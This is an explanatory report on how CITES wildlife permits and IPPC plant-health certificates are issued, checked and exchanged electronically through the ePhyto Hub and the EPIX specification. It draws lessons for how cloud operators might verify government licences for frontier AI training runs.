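# Electronic exchange of CITES permits and plant-health certificates as models for verifying AI licences

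## What a permit check has to establish

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) and the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) are treaties that control cross-border trade through official documents. Under CITES, listed animals and plants may cross a border only with a permit or certificate. The IPPC sets a common form for the certificates in which one country declares that a consignment of plants meets another country's pest rules. In both systems, the body that issues a document and the officials who rely on it usually work for different governments, and for decades those officials relied on stamped paper. Both treaties now have electronic alternatives. The IPPC has a central server, the ePhyto Hub, that passes certificates between governments, and CITES has a common data specification, EPIX. Some people want governments to license the training of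 the most powerful AI models. Such licensing would face a similar difficulty, since a company in one country might have to rely on a licence from another country's government.

### What the two documents certify

CITES took effect in 1975. By January 2026 it had 185 parties and covered more than 40,900 species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2026). The species are listed in three appendices. Appendix I covers species that face extinction, and commercial trade in them is generally illegal. Appendix II, which holds about 97% of listed species, allows commercial trade under permit. Appendix III covers species for which a single country has asked the others for help.

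A CITES export permit records a decision by the exporting state. The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973) lists the findings that must come first. For an Appendix II species, a national Scientific Authority must advise that the export will not harm the species' survival. The national Management Authority, which issues the permits, must then satisfy itself that the specimen was not obtained in breach of that country's wildlife laws, and that a live animal will travel with as little risk of injury as possible. Appendix I species also need an import permit, which the importing country grants only if the use is not primarily commercial and, for a live specimen, if the recipient can house and care for it.

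A phytosanitary (plant-health) certificate is closer to an inspection report. The exporting country's National Plant Protection Organization (NPPO) issues it, but the plants have to meet the importing country's rules. Under the IPPC standard *Phytosanitary certificates* (2022), only a technically qualified public officer authorized by the NPPO may issue one, and "public" means employed by some level of government. The certificate should not include information about commercial quality, pesticide residues or human health. It is meant to let the importing country's NPPO accept the consignment without repeating all the work.

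### How the paper travels

Suppose an exporter in the Democratic Republic of the Congo wants to send 100 Red-fronted Parrots to a buyer in Thailand. The exporter applies to the Management Authority, which consults the Scientific Authority. If the Management Authority approves the export, an official fills in the standard CITES form with a unique number, an expiry date, the names and addresses of both traders, the species, a code for the birds' source (W for wild), and the quantity. The official attaches a numbered security stamp and cancels it with a signature and seal, so that nobody can peel it off and use it elsewhere.

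The exporter then brings the birds and the permit to Customs at the port. An officer checks the crates, writes the number of birds actually leaving on the permit, then signs and stamps it. The permit travels with the shipment. On arrival, the importer hands it to the inspecting officials, and the importing country's Management Authority must cancel and keep it. In the United States, the federal rule *What CITES documents do I present at the port?* likewise requires a trader with an ordinary export permit to present the original for validation on export and surrender it on import. The Fish and Wildlife Service, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, and Customs and Border Protection share most of the US enforcement.

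Plant certificates take a similar route from the exporting NPPO through the exporter to the importing NPPO. They normally accompany the consignment, though they may go by mail if the importing NPPO agrees, and they must be there when the goods arrive. *ePhyto*, an article by NAPPO, the regional plant-protection body for North America, describes shipments from US Gulf ports that reached Mexico faster than the mail. Unloading could not begin without the original certificates, so somebody would fly to Mexico with them. More routine deliveries of certificates cost US exporters at least $25 a shipment, according to a presentation to the WTO (2024).

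### The four parts of a check

An official who receives one of these documents has to establish four things about it:

- Genuine: the right authority issued it.
- Unaltered: nobody has changed it since.
- Current: it has not expired, and nobody has withdrawn it or used it up.
- Matching: it covers this holder and this activity.

National rules include these same checks, although the treaties do not set them out under these headings. The US rule on valid CITES documents, which FindLaw reproduces, requires among other things that a document be authentic and free of unauthorized changes, that the trader be the person named on it, and that the contents of the shipment match the description. The parrot permit can fail any of these requirements.

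A permit check has to establish that the Management Authority decided to issue the permit, as well as that the document is genuine. A thief who steals a blank form from the authority's office and fills it in for 100 parrots has the right paper and letterhead, but the authority never approved the permit. Interpol staff told the researchers Wyatt and Cao that government employees may steal blank CITES permits and sell them, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. *Addressing corruption in CITES documentation processes* (Outhwaite, 2020) reports a worse case from Guinea, where a former head of the Management Authority, who eventually went to prison, kept signed official documents after leaving the post and sold them to anyone who wanted to export a listed species.

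An inspector can check the signature and the security stamp to detect forged permits. The CITES Parties' resolution *Permits and certificates*, last amended in late 2025, recommends that every Party send the treaty's Secretariat three specimen signatures of each official who may sign. The stamp is a weaker guide because not every country uses it. In *Use of security stamps* (2025), the Secretariat announced to all Parties that Nicaragua would stop attaching stamps until further notice, so a Nicaraguan permit without one may be valid. A careful forgery can also pass a visual inspection. In 2009, hunting trophies from five Marco Polo sheep and two markhor went from Tajikistan to Russia on false permits. According to Outhwaite, the fraud was discovered only when someone compared the permits with the details that Russia's Management Authority had on record.

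The exporter could also alter a real permit, changing 100 parrots to 200. In 2016 the CITES Secretariat identified a Congolese permit for 200 wild Grey Parrots bound for Thailand, which the Management Authority appeared to have granted for 100 Red-fronted Parrots. Somebody had apparently changed both the number and the species. The Parties' rule is to refuse any permit with erasures or crossings-out unless the issuing authority has stamped and signed the change. This rule catches clumsy alterations, but inspectors need the issuer's copy to detect skilful ones. A Vietnamese journalist showed this with a permit for trade in primates. Apart from the date of issue, the version on file in Vietnam was "virtually entirely changed" from the one that Laos had issued.

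A permit can cease to be current in several ways, and expiry is the easiest to spot. A CITES export permit shows its expiry date and lasts at most six months, after which it has no legal value (with a narrow exception for timber). Plant certificates vary more, because either the exporting or the importing country may set a period. Withdrawal doesn't show on the paper, so the issuer has to tell everyone else. When Australia lost a re-export permit in transit through New Zealand, the Secretariat sent a CITES notice (2024) to all Parties with the permit's number. The permit was dated 29 October and the notice 12 December. Another CITES notice (2024) lists lost permits from Madagascar by permit number and stamp number. An inspector would have to search such notices to know that a permit was no longer valid.

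A permit can also be used twice. The exporter ships 100 parrots, keeps or recovers the paper, and ships 100 more. The permit is accurate and unexpired, but it has already been used. Outhwaite describes how this worked with rhino horn from South African trophy hunts. Importers in Vietnam declared the horn only if Customs happened to inspect them. Otherwise, they kept the permits and reused them until they expired. Milliken and Shaw, who documented the practice, calculated that 74% of South Africa's rhino horn exports to Vietnam went undeclared on arrival.

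Matching is different because an inspector cannot confirm it from the document alone and has to look in the crate. Under the US rule, a shipment may hold fewer specimens than the permit states but not more, and the holder cannot transfer the permit. Traders break both kinds of limit. In some of the South African hunts, for example, people shot rhinos on permits that named someone else. Outhwaite finds that false statements about where specimens came from appear to be a common form of abuse, usually with wild animals labelled "captive-bred". An inspector may not be able to detect these false statements even after opening the crate.

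A full check therefore needs evidence from several places. An inspector can read the expiry date on the permit and look at the birds in the crate, but has to check the issuer's records to confirm that the authority issued this permit, in these words, and that it is still valid. The importing country can ask the exporting state to confirm this. The Parties recommend that the exporting state answer within 15 days, or within 30 if it cannot verify the permit at once, which is a long time to hold live parrots. In practice, inspectors seem to ask only when something looks wrong. The US rule provides for such requests mainly where officials have reliable information or reasonable grounds for doubt. Outhwaite, drawing on an OECD study, reports that importing countries are very unlikely to challenge a shipment whose papers seem correct, often because they fear the repercussions of questioning the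 issuing authority's integrity.

A check of this kind also depends on the issuer's honesty. In 2001 four gorillas travelled from Nigeria to a Malaysian zoo on apparently valid permits that described them as captive-bred. They were wild-caught, and the CITES Secretariat's investigation found that the Nigerian authorities had known this. An inspector would have missed the false description, because the permits were real, unaltered and unexpired, and matched the species and number of animals.

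### Endorsement, the paper remedy for reuse

Endorsement is the stamp, signature and actual quantity that an inspecting official adds to a CITES permit at export. *Physical endorsement of permits and certificates* (2018), a paper by Australia and Switzerland for the treaty's Standing Committee, lists its purposes. Endorsement proves that the exporter presented the permit before the goods left. It records how many specimens were actually shipped, since exporters often apply for more than they ship. It shows the importing country that an official found that the shipment matched the permit. It also marks the permit as used, so if an exporter tries to ship a second 100 parrots on the same permit, the export block will already be filled in.

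The quantity also helps when an exporter uses only part of a permit. If the exporter ships 60 parrots and asks for a new permit for the other 40, the Management Authority should first obtain proof of what has already been shipped, for which a copy of the endorsed permit is enough. When the shipment arrives, the importing authority takes the permit out of circulation. These controls work only if there is exactly one original. The treaty therefore requires authorities to mark copies as copies and forbids their use in place of the original, though photocopied permits have allegedly accompanied containers of rosewood from Madagascar. The controls also fail if nobody collects the original on arrival, which is how the Vietnamese rhino horn permits stayed in circulation.

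Australia and Switzerland thought the endorsement procedure had become unworkable. The port of Shanghai handled the equivalent of 37 million containers in 2017, and the United States imported more than 42 million CITES specimens in 2015. Officials at busy ports cannot open and check every shipment. If they stamp permits anyway, the importing country wrongly believes that an inspection took place, and responsibility for a false declaration moves from the exporter to the official. The two governments proposed letting exporters or their agents endorse permits themselves, with a customs declaration number as evidence, and making them liable for false declarations. The endorsement would still record that the permit had been presented and help prevent its reuse. It would give the importing country less assurance about the contents, although perhaps not much less than a stamp given without an inspection.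 The current resolution still calls for an inspecting official to endorse the permit. If the endorsement is missing, the importing authority should contact the exporting authority before deciding whether to accept the permit.

Reuse is harder to prevent with electronic permits because a file has no single original to stamp or confiscate. The CITES Parties now recommend that electronic systems block a second movement under a single-use permit, receive notice from the importing country, where possible, when a permit has been used, and let the authorities of any Party check whether it is valid or spent. The IPPC standard requires the data in an electronic plant certificate to pass between national plant protection organizations (NPPOs) by secure and authenticated means, and a scan sent by e-mail does not count as an electronic certificate.

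### The proposed AI licence

An AI licence would be a government's permission to carry out a specified training run of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialized chips, in which a model learns from data. Such licences are a proposal, and no treaty provides for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is one of several works that suggest some form of prior approval by governments. The United States may have moved partly in this direction. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's August 2026 framework for frontier models is voluntary only in name.

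Lawfare notes that many AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, and *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that such companies act as intermediaries for regulators. A developer might therefore bring a licence from its own government to a cloud operator, the company that runs the data center, in another country. The operator would have to check that the government issued the licence and has not withdrawn it, that no one has raised the amount of computation it permits, and that it covers this developer and this training run. The licence would resemble a CITES permit more than a plant certificate, because it would allow a limited activity that the holder could use up, and a dishonest developer could show the same file to two operators on the same day. Public officials do the checking under both treaties, whereas the cloud operator would be a private company checking its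 own customer.

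## How the ePhyto Hub works

The IPPC's work on electronic certificates began with a meeting in the Netherlands in January 2006, according to a history by the IPPC (2020). The Hub came into full operation in July 2019. Until then, governments that exchanged plant certificates electronically mostly used point-to-point exchange, which links two countries' computer systems directly, with no central server.

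### The cost of linking countries in pairs

The Netherlands was one of the first countries to build such links. It started work on its certification system, CLIENT, in 2001. Before another country could connect to CLIENT, the two governments had to negotiate an access agreement, and then both usually had to adjust their software. Bryant Christie Inc.'s *A Global ePhyto Feasibility Study* (2014), written for the IPPC, describes uneven results. Kenya could send the Netherlands data on cut flowers but could not receive Dutch ePhytos. The United States received Dutch ePhytos for seeds only and sent none back. China accepted electronic certificates for animal products, and the Dutch hoped to add plants later.

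CLIENT cost €6 million, but about 99% of that went on the Dutch national system rather than on links with other countries. Pogorelsky (2023), in *Ex Post Evaluation of ePhyto Solution*, cites the 2014 study for a higher figure of US$8-10 million for some countries' national systems. A link cost much less than a national system, but a country needed one for every partner. By one estimate, negotiating terms with each new partner cost the United States US$50,000. The Dutch thought a link could cost much less than that if the partner already had a good system. If it did not, officials had to meet in person and costs could start at €50,000.

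These costs grow quickly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of countries. Linking *n* countries directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so 100 countries need 4,950, but only 100 connections if they use a hub. A 101st country would need 100 new links without the hub and one connection with it. At US$50,000 each, all 4,950 links would cost about US$248 million. Nobody would build them all, since many pairs of countries trade few plants, but New Zealand alone had 80 trading partners, and linking to each would cost US$4 million in total before upkeep. Bryant Christie Inc. estimated that a hub would cost US$300,000-400,000 to develop, about as much as seven of the US agreements.

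The comparison slightly overstates the hub's advantage. Negotiations were expensive largely because each pair of countries had to agree on its own transmission method, data format and rules. Bryant Christie Inc. argued that if all countries used the same ones, direct links and a hub could coexist, much as people with different e-mail providers can write to each other. It therefore recommended common standards first, but still favoured a hub, partly to get countries to adopt those standards.

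### The common format

The main standard is Appendix 1 to ISPM 12, the standard on plant certificates. The IPPC's governing body adopted the appendix in April 2014, a month after the study. (The IPPC's later funding application dates it to 2012, when a draft went out for consultation.) Under the appendix, countries are to put the certificate into XML, a text format that labels each piece of data so that a computer can tell the botanical name from the quantity. An accompanying map shows the label for each part of the certificate.

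The appendix also encourages countries to use shared codes and terms instead of free text. Country names become two-letter codes, and plants and pests take their scientific names from a common database. There are recommended lists for packaging, units of measurement, ports of entry, treatments and pesticides. With these codes, an importing country's software can compare a certificate with that country's pest rules without anyone retyping or translating it. Formally, the IPPC offers the appendix "for reference purposes only", but according to *IPPC ePhyto Solution*, a profile of the project last updated in 2024, the IPPC decides which version of the data format countries on the Hub use.

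Some parts of the certificate have been hard to standardize. In 2014 some countries recorded any treatment in the treatment field, others only fumigation, and others only fumigation with methyl bromide. Additional declarations are still a problem. In these, the exporting country confirms something specific, such as the absence of a named pest from the growing area. In March 2026 the parties agreed to test a way of harmonizing these declarations, if they can find the resources. STDF's *Summary ECAC 12th Virtual Meeting* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the IPPC was still working on full support for mixed consignments in the system.

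### One consignment through the Hub

Suppose a grower in Uganda sells 200 boxes of cut roses to a buyer in the United Kingdom. The steps below follow the technical requirements that the IPPC (2017) approved before the Hub opened. The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which built and runs the Hub, has since released several updates, so some details may have changed.

The grower or an agent enters the shipment's details into Uganda's national system and applies for a certificate. The Ugandan NPPO inspects or tests the roses against the UK's import rules, as it would for a paper certificate. If the roses pass, an authorized officer issues the certificate. The national system then produces the XML file, which contains the paper form's statement that the NPPO has inspected or tested the plants and considers them free from the pests the importing country has specified. Uganda's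 NPPO should also give the grower the certificate number.

Next, Uganda's system puts the file into an electronic envelope. The Hub uses the information on the outside, called the header, to deliver it.

| Header field | What it contains | For the roses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From | Two-letter code of the exporting country | UG |
| To | Two-letter code of the importing country | GB |
| Certificate type | 851 for export, 657 for re-export | 851 |
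| Certificate status | 70 issued, 39 approved, 40 withdrawn, 41 rejected | 70 |
| Certificate number | The exporting NPPO's number, up to 60 characters | The number given to the grower |

Each envelope carries one certificate to one country. If the roses pass through a third country that also needs the certificate, Uganda sends a second envelope containing the same file. This is a little clumsy, but it lets the Hub route certificates without opening them.

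Uganda's system connects to the Hub and identifies itself. The Hub checks the header, properly records the envelope, and only then replies with a tracking number. If Uganda receives no reply, it should not assume that the Hub has the certificate.

The envelope now waits in the importing country's "mailbox" (IPPC, 2019). Each country chooses how to empty its mailbox. Under the "pull" method, the UK's system can connect at any time and collect up to 50 envelopes at once. Under the "push" method, the Hub delivers them to the UK's system on a schedule, by default every two hours during office hours in the capital. Neither method requires both countries' systems to be online at the same time.

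When the file arrives, the UK's system acknowledges it by sending the tracking number back to the Hub, and the Hub deletes the envelope. If delivery keeps failing, the Hub deletes the envelope after a set period, five days by default, and e-mails both NPPOs. Uganda can ask about the envelope at any time and will get one of four answers: it is awaiting delivery, it has been delivered, delivery failed, or the Hub has no record of it. If there is no record, either Uganda gave the wrong number or a serious failure destroyed the data. Uganda can send the certificate again if delivery failed or the Hub has no record of the envelope.

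"Delivered" means only that the UK's computer has the file. British officials still have to decide whether to accept the certificate and whether to inspect the roses. Two countries can agree to exchange "approved" or "rejected" status messages, but only if their national systems can process them. STDF reports that the IPPC was also working on digital acknowledgements in late 2025.

The electronic certificate may well arrive before the roses, so officials have time to spot an error while the flowers are still in the air. For this reason, the IPPC standard encourages countries to ask for a named contact in the importing country. A paper certificate can sometimes say just "To order" when the recipient isn't yet known.

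### Withdrawing or replacing a certificate

If the buyer cancels and the roses never leave, Uganda's NPPO should revoke the certificate by sending a new message through the Hub with the status "withdrawn". The Hub has probably deleted the original envelope by then, so it cannot cancel anything itself. The UK's system has to find the earlier certificate and mark it as withdrawn. It must read the withdrawal in the certificate file, because the status in the header is only for the Hub's own reporting.

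Corrections work similarly. An NPPO may make a small change to a paper certificate if it stamps, dates and countersigns the change, but an ePhyto allows no such changes. If the grower finds that there are only 180 boxes, the NPPO revokes the first certificate and issues another with a different certificate number. An inspector therefore no longer has to judge whether a crossing-out is official. A withdrawal can reach the UK within hours, faster than a CITES notice about a lost permit.

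A re-export can involve both paper and electronic certificates. If the British buyer sells some of the roses on to a customer in Norway, the UK's NPPO can issue an electronic re-export certificate and attach the Ugandan ePhyto to it. If Uganda had issued a paper certificate, the UK would attach a scan. If the re-export certificate is on paper, the UK's NPPO prints the Ugandan ePhyto and stamps, dates and countersigns the printout to make it a certified copy.

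### What the Hub checks and stores

Under the 2017 requirements, the Hub must not read the certificate inside the envelope. It checks that the header is complete, that the country codes are valid, and that the sender is the country in the "From" field. It does not compare the certificate with the importing country's pest rules. The current Hub seems to check slightly more, since an update from the IPPC (2026) mentions Hub validation rules in connection with packaging codes, which appear inside the certificate. That would still be a check on form, like a website rejecting a telephone number that contains letters.

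Each country's system identifies itself with a digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card separate from the plant certificate. The NPPO obtains it from a commercial or public authority that major web browsers or operating systems already trust, and UNICC registers it. Every time Uganda's system connects, the Hub checks that its digital certificate is valid and has not been revoked, and Uganda's system should check the Hub's in return. Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects online banking, encrypts the connection.

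The certificate is encrypted on its way from Uganda to the Hub and from the Hub to the UK, but IPPC's *Security of ePhytos* (2016) explains that it is unencrypted while it sits at the Hub. Two countries can agree to encrypt their certificates from end to end, but the system does not do so by default. The British system checks the Hub's identity, not Uganda's, so the UK relies on UNICC to identify Uganda correctly and pass on the file unchanged. UNICC limits access to a small team and logs every entry. This is probably secure enough for shipments of roses, but every country on the Hub has to trust UNICC as its operator.

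The Hub deletes each envelope after delivery, although copies can remain in encrypted backups for up to four weeks. It logs who sent what to whom and when, including the certificate's number, type and status, and keeps the log online for one year and in an archive for seven more. Bryant Christie Inc. had recommended keeping no records of transmissions, but the final design included the log so that countries could audit the exchange, at the expense of some secrecy. Each NPPO can see the log entries for certificates it has sent or received.

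Nobody can therefore use the Hub to look up whether a certificate is valid. An NPPO can collect only the certificates addressed to it and track only those it has sent. The standard list of statuses also does not include "used", so if a trader tried to bring in a second load of roses on the same certificate, the UK would have to notice from its own records. That should be easier than with paper, because the UK holds the data and the trader has no original to present again, but the Hub does not prevent reuse.

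The Hub also cannot check whether an inspection was honest. If an officer in Uganda certifies roses that nobody has looked at, the file will be genuine, unaltered and current, and the Hub will deliver it like any other. Forgery by outsiders has become harder, though, because a stolen blank form is no longer enough. An outsider now needs access to an NPPO's system, or an accomplice who has it, to get a false certificate into the Hub.

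### What it cost to build

The main funder was the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), which supports food-safety and plant- and animal-health projects in developing countries. When it approved the money in 2015, only ten countries had working ePhyto systems, of which five could only send certificates and five could only receive them. The project ran from December 2016 to April 2020 on a budget of US$1.728 million, of which US$1.12 million came from the STDF and the rest was in kind. The total budget would cover about 35 bilateral agreements at US$50,000 each.

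It was also well above the 2014 estimate of US$450,000-650,000 for a hub and a basic national system together. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the budget also covered pilots in Ghana, Samoa and Sri Lanka, among other things, but left out what the World Bank and other organizations spent on helping countries to connect. Pogorelsky, who evaluated the project for the STDF, could not determine how much that was. Even if it was several times the project budget, a hub would still look cheap compared with thousands of separate links.

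### GeNS and the European Union

A hub is of little use to a country that has no system to connect to it. In a 2014 survey for the feasibility study, almost 42% of the NPPOs that replied said they would need both technical and financial help to start developing one. About two-thirds would rather have a ready-made system than build their own.

The IPPC provides the Generic ePhyto National System (GeNS), a web application that runs on UNICC's servers, so an NPPO can use it without writing its own software. Exporters use it to apply for certificates, and officers use it to issue them, send them through the Hub and receive certificates from other countries. An administrator at the NPPO creates the accounts and decides what each user may do. For example, an exporter can apply for a certificate but not issue one. Uganda uses GeNS, so the rose grower in the example would fill in a GeNS form.

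By April 2023, 49 NPPOs were using GeNS or preparing to. Of these, 24 were actively exchanging certificates with it, about a third of all the countries then exchanging through the Hub. UNICC runs both the Hub and the national system for these countries, which saves them money but makes them more dependent on a single operator.

The European Union already had its own system, TRACES (the Trade Control and Expert System), for the certificates that accompany imports of plants and animals. In 2020 the IPPC and the EU connected TRACES to the Hub. A country that can send ePhytos through the Hub can now send them to the EU without building a separate link to TRACES. This must have made the Hub much more attractive to exporters in Africa and elsewhere who sell to Europe. The IPPC is now using the connection in an EU-funded project with five Central African countries.

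### How widely countries use it

In April 2021, 50 countries were regularly exchanging certificates through the Hub. The number reached 75 two years later and 96 by October 2025, according to the IPPC (2025). In March 2026 the IPPC announced that the number had reached 100. IPPC's *Strengthening global digital phytosanitary certification* (2026) counts 151 registered countries by May 2026, so up to a third of them do not yet exchange any certificates. Many of these are poorer states. The totals seem to include some territories, since the 2024 project profile lists the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong among the participating countries.

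IPPC pages from 2026 give two figures for the number of certificates the Hub carries each month. The March update gives an average of 300,000, up from 250,000, while the June article gives "over 250 000", which may be an older figure that nobody updated. These figures imply 3 to 3.6 million certificates a year, up from an annual rate of about 1.3 million (107,000 a month) at the end of 2021. This is probably still a minority of the world's plant certificates, since two NPPOs in the 2014 survey each reported issuing 2-3 million a year, together more than the Hub carries today.

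An NPPO may send an ePhyto only if the importing country accepts it, and countries still decide this partner by partner, so having 100 countries on the Hub doesn't necessarily mean that all 4,950 pairs use it. The Philippines and Australia tested their exchange together before switching to the Hub in October 2025. Nearly 100 countries were active by then, and the Philippines was exchanging with more than 25 partners, according to PortCalls' *PH improves ePhyto exchange with Australia and Thailand*. Canada, Brazil and the Philippines were all listed as participants in 2024, yet Canada planned to start accepting ePhytos from the other two only on 25 November 2026, according to the freight company CanFlow Global's *CFIA ePhyto Expansion* (2026). The Hub has removed most of the technical negotiation between countries, but they still have to agree to trust each other's certificates.

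Some countries also exchange certificates outside the Hub. *Phytosanitary certificate (ePhyto)*, a profile of the standard, lists a regional platform run by the Pacific Alliance, a Latin American trade bloc, and direct links between governments. These channels use the same IPPC format, much as was hoped in the 2014 study.

In most cases, the NPPOs and traders whom Pogorelsky interviewed for the 2023 evaluation were still printing ePhytos and sending the copies with the goods in case something went wrong, so they had saved only modest amounts of paper. Uganda, however, had already moved to electronic certificates alone.

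Evidence since then suggests that the move away from paper is happening one route at a time. CanFlow Global expects that paper certificates will no longer delay Canadian imports from Brazil and the Philippines. But in June 2026 the airline association IATA was still calling for more countries to recognize each other's electronic certificates so that paperless trade could spread, according to STDF's *Summary Report of the 13th Virtual Meeting* (2026). At the same meeting the International Trade Centre, a UN and WTO agency, drew on a project in Bhutan to recommend that future ePhyto projects include work on mutual recognition. An exporter whose roses will wilt within days has good reason to keep a printed copy until the importing country confirms that it doesn't need one. There may be reason to keep one afterwards too, because the Hub failed for about 33 hours in January 2026.

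## Why CITES has a specification but no working exchange

In 2013, a year before the IPPC's feasibility study came out, the CITES Parties were planning their own central server, called the Electronic Permit Information eXchange (EPIX). The name now refers to a set of technical specifications, and in early 2025 CITES still had no fully functioning exchange of permits between governments.

### From clearing-house to specification

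The Parties gave the job to a working group of the Standing Committee, which steers the treaty between its main conferences, and to the UN Environment Programme's World Conservation Monitoring Centre (UNEP-WCMC). Under Decision 16.54, set out in CITES's *Electronic permitting*, EPIX was "to act as a clearing-house of CITES e-permits and certificates" and to give developing regions a ready-to-use permitting system. In Decision 16.30, CITES named EPIX as an example of affordable off-the-shelf permitting software, so at this stage the name covered both the clearing-house and the permitting system. The IPPC later built a similar pair, with the Hub as the clearing-house and GeNS as the ready-made system.

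The Parties renewed the plan in 2016. Under the new version, EPIX would transmit permits and serve as a central registry where Management Authorities and Customs could validate them, and the working group would learn from the IPPC's work on ePhytos. A year later Switzerland, France and UNEP-WCMC completed a feasibility study, and UNEP-WCMC built a prototype hub. According to CITES's *Electronic systems and information technologies* (2019), the evaluation of the prototype showed that a secure hub would need a lot of preparatory work, agreements between Parties, and substantial funds to build and maintain. Switzerland and France decided to connect their systems directly instead.

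EPIX took on its present meaning in October 2018, in an information paper that Switzerland, as chair of the working group, wrote with the treaty's Secretariat. The paper, CITES (2018), defined EPIX as the exchange of permit information between the administrations of two or more countries, using standards that CITES recommends, and stated that it was not a piece of software or a system. Parties could follow the standards or make their own arrangements. The Parties never adopted the paper, but their later decisions follow its definition, calling for "standards and solutions" for EPIX rather than for a registry.

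Early work on direct exchange was promising. By 2019 Switzerland and France had finished their technical tests and were preparing to test the control procedures, including reports of how many specimens had actually crossed the border. Switzerland had begun similar work with Norway, and China, the Czech Republic, Malaysia, Singapore, Sweden and Thailand had expressed interest. An online workshop in April 2020 was meant to start more pilots. Afterwards the UN's regional commissions for Europe and for Asia and the Pacific set up a task force for governments to compare their experience, according to CITES's *Electronic systems and information technologies, and authentication and control of permits* (2022). By 2022 the Secretariat had also published detailed EPIX guidelines.

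The task force met for the last time on 9 May 2023. Its chair and the two UN commissions closed it because the Standing Committee's working group now had the same task. One person chaired both bodies, so the closure itself may not have mattered much, but the pilots had not led to regular exchange. CITES's *Electronic systems and information technology* (2025), a Secretariat document for the Standing Committee's February 2025 meeting, refers to "the absence of fully functioning EPIX". This was the working group's reason for postponing a question about data protection, not a formal finding by the Committee, but other evidence supports it. None of the 163 Parties that replied to a UN survey in 2023 reported a system that exchanged permits with other countries. According to *CITES Permit/Certificate (CPC)*, an online profile of the permit's data standard, there are no global platforms for exchanging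 electronic CITES permits.

### The trader passes on only a number

Electronic permits have two weaknesses that paper permits do not. Anyone with a text editor can change the file, and Customs cannot stamp it as used. The workflow in the 2018 CITES paper deals with both by recognising only one valid permit, the record in the issuing authority's database, which the trader never holds.

Suppose the Congolese exporter applies again to send 100 Red-fronted Parrots to Thailand, and both countries follow this workflow:

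1. The exporter applies to the Congolese Management Authority.
2. The Management Authority approves the export, creates a record in its database and gives the exporter the permit number. It may also print the permit, but it marks the printout "COPY" and nobody can use it officially.
3. The exporter sends the number to the buyer in Thailand.
4. The buyer gives the number to Thai Customs or to the Thai Management Authority.
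5. The Thai authority sends the number to the Congolese authority and asks for the permit data.
6. The Congolese authority's system sends the data back.

The Thai officials then compare the data with the birds in the crates. A forger gains nothing by changing 100 to 200 on the printout, because the officials read the quantity from the Congolese record. A stolen blank form is useless unless the thief can also create a record. If the Congolese authority withdraws the permit, the reply to the next request will show this, so nobody has to search old CITES notices for the permit number.

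To prevent reuse, the Congolese authority also has to learn that the parrots have been shipped. The 2018 draft includes a message called "CONFIRM QUANTITIES", presumably so that the Thai authority can report how many birds arrived. The Congolese authority can then close the record, which serves the same function as the stamp. If the exporter sends another 100 parrots under the same permit number, the Thai authority's request will fail. The Parties later recommended that issuing systems receive notice when a permit has been used, which would also help prevent reuse.

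In 2018 the draft still allowed only three answers about a permit's status: "valid", "cancelled" and "not available". "Not available" covered every other status in the issuing country's system, so a used permit would presumably get the same answer as a suspended one. A Thai officer would know not to release the birds, but could not tell an attempted fraud from an administrative delay. Switzerland and the Secretariat asked the working group to define a fuller set of statuses, including "used".

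The workflow also fails if the importing country never requests the permit. Vietnamese importers could still have reused their rhino horn permits by not declaring the first horn on arrival. Vietnam would then neither request the permit nor confirm the quantity, so the permit number would still look valid when the second horn arrived. South Africa could close part of this gap alone by having its Customs officers report to the Management Authority what left the country, which CITES recommends as part of a national electronic system. An export recorded in March would make it hard to explain a horn that arrived in July on the same permit.

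### Asking for a permit and sending it unasked

With an ePhyto, by contrast, the exporting country sends the certificate without waiting to be asked, as Uganda does when it exports roses to the United Kingdom.

| | ePhyto | EPIX as drafted in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts the exchange | The exporting country | The importing country |
| What the trader passes on | Often nothing, though many still send a printout | The permit number |
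| If the exporting country's system is down when the goods arrive | The certificate has usually arrived already | The importing country cannot get the permit data |
| How the importing country learns of a withdrawal | The exporting country sends a second message | The reply to its request shows it |
| How officials detect reuse | The importing country searches its own records | The issuing authority closes the record once it learns of the use |
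| Who can receive the document | The country to which the sender addresses it | Any authority that the issuer accepts as entitled to ask |

Each approach seems to suit its document. A plant certificate covers one consignment, and officials in the importing country mainly want to see it early, so they can find mistakes before the roses arrive. A CITES permit allows trade in a limited quantity of something scarce, and the exporting country has to account for what has left, so it is more important to have a single record of what remains on the permit. A request also returns the permit's current status, whereas the UK's copy of an ePhyto will be out of date if a withdrawal message is lost.

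But answering requests demands more of the issuing authority. Once Uganda has sent its certificate, its system can go offline without affecting the roses. The Congolese authority's server would have to respond whenever a shipment arrived, at any hour, for as long as the permit was valid, and even a short failure would matter for a shipment of live parrots. The 2018 CITES paper warns that an authority may become liable if goods arrive and it cannot supply the permit because a server has failed.

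The issuing authority also has to know whether the agency requesting a permit should have access to it. Its system can check that a request comes from, say, another country's finance ministry, but not whether that ministry has a role in handling CITES permits. Switzerland and the Secretariat therefore proposed that the Secretariat keep a list of the agencies each country had authorized. A country that sends ePhytos mostly avoids this problem because it chooses the recipient.

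Either approach can work with or without a hub. A diagram in the 2018 paper shows a permit request passing through one, and some governments send each other ePhytos directly. CITES could therefore have kept the hub and still had a single authoritative record, but it gave up the hub for other reasons.

### The argument over a hub

Switzerland and the Secretariat wanted standards that would work with either a hub or direct links. They pointed out that Management Authorities would often have to fit in with their governments' wider plans, which already differed. The ASEAN countries of South-East Asia had agreed to exchange certificates through a regional hub, while the European Union used direct links for customs data. But where the 2018 paper compares the two designs, it finds either no difference or an advantage for direct links. Switzerland was testing a direct link at the time, which may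 have influenced the comparison.

Reliability was one of their main concerns. If countries connect directly and one system fails, only that country's partners lose contact with it, whereas a hub's failure cuts off everyone. The ePhyto Hub's 33-hour outage in January 2026 proved them right, though 33 hours is only about 0.4% of a year. Direct exchange would probably have fewer large failures but more small ones. Thailand's access to Congolese permits, for example, would depend on a server run by the Congolese authority, and it is far from obvious that all 185 Parties could keep their servers running more reliably than the Hub.

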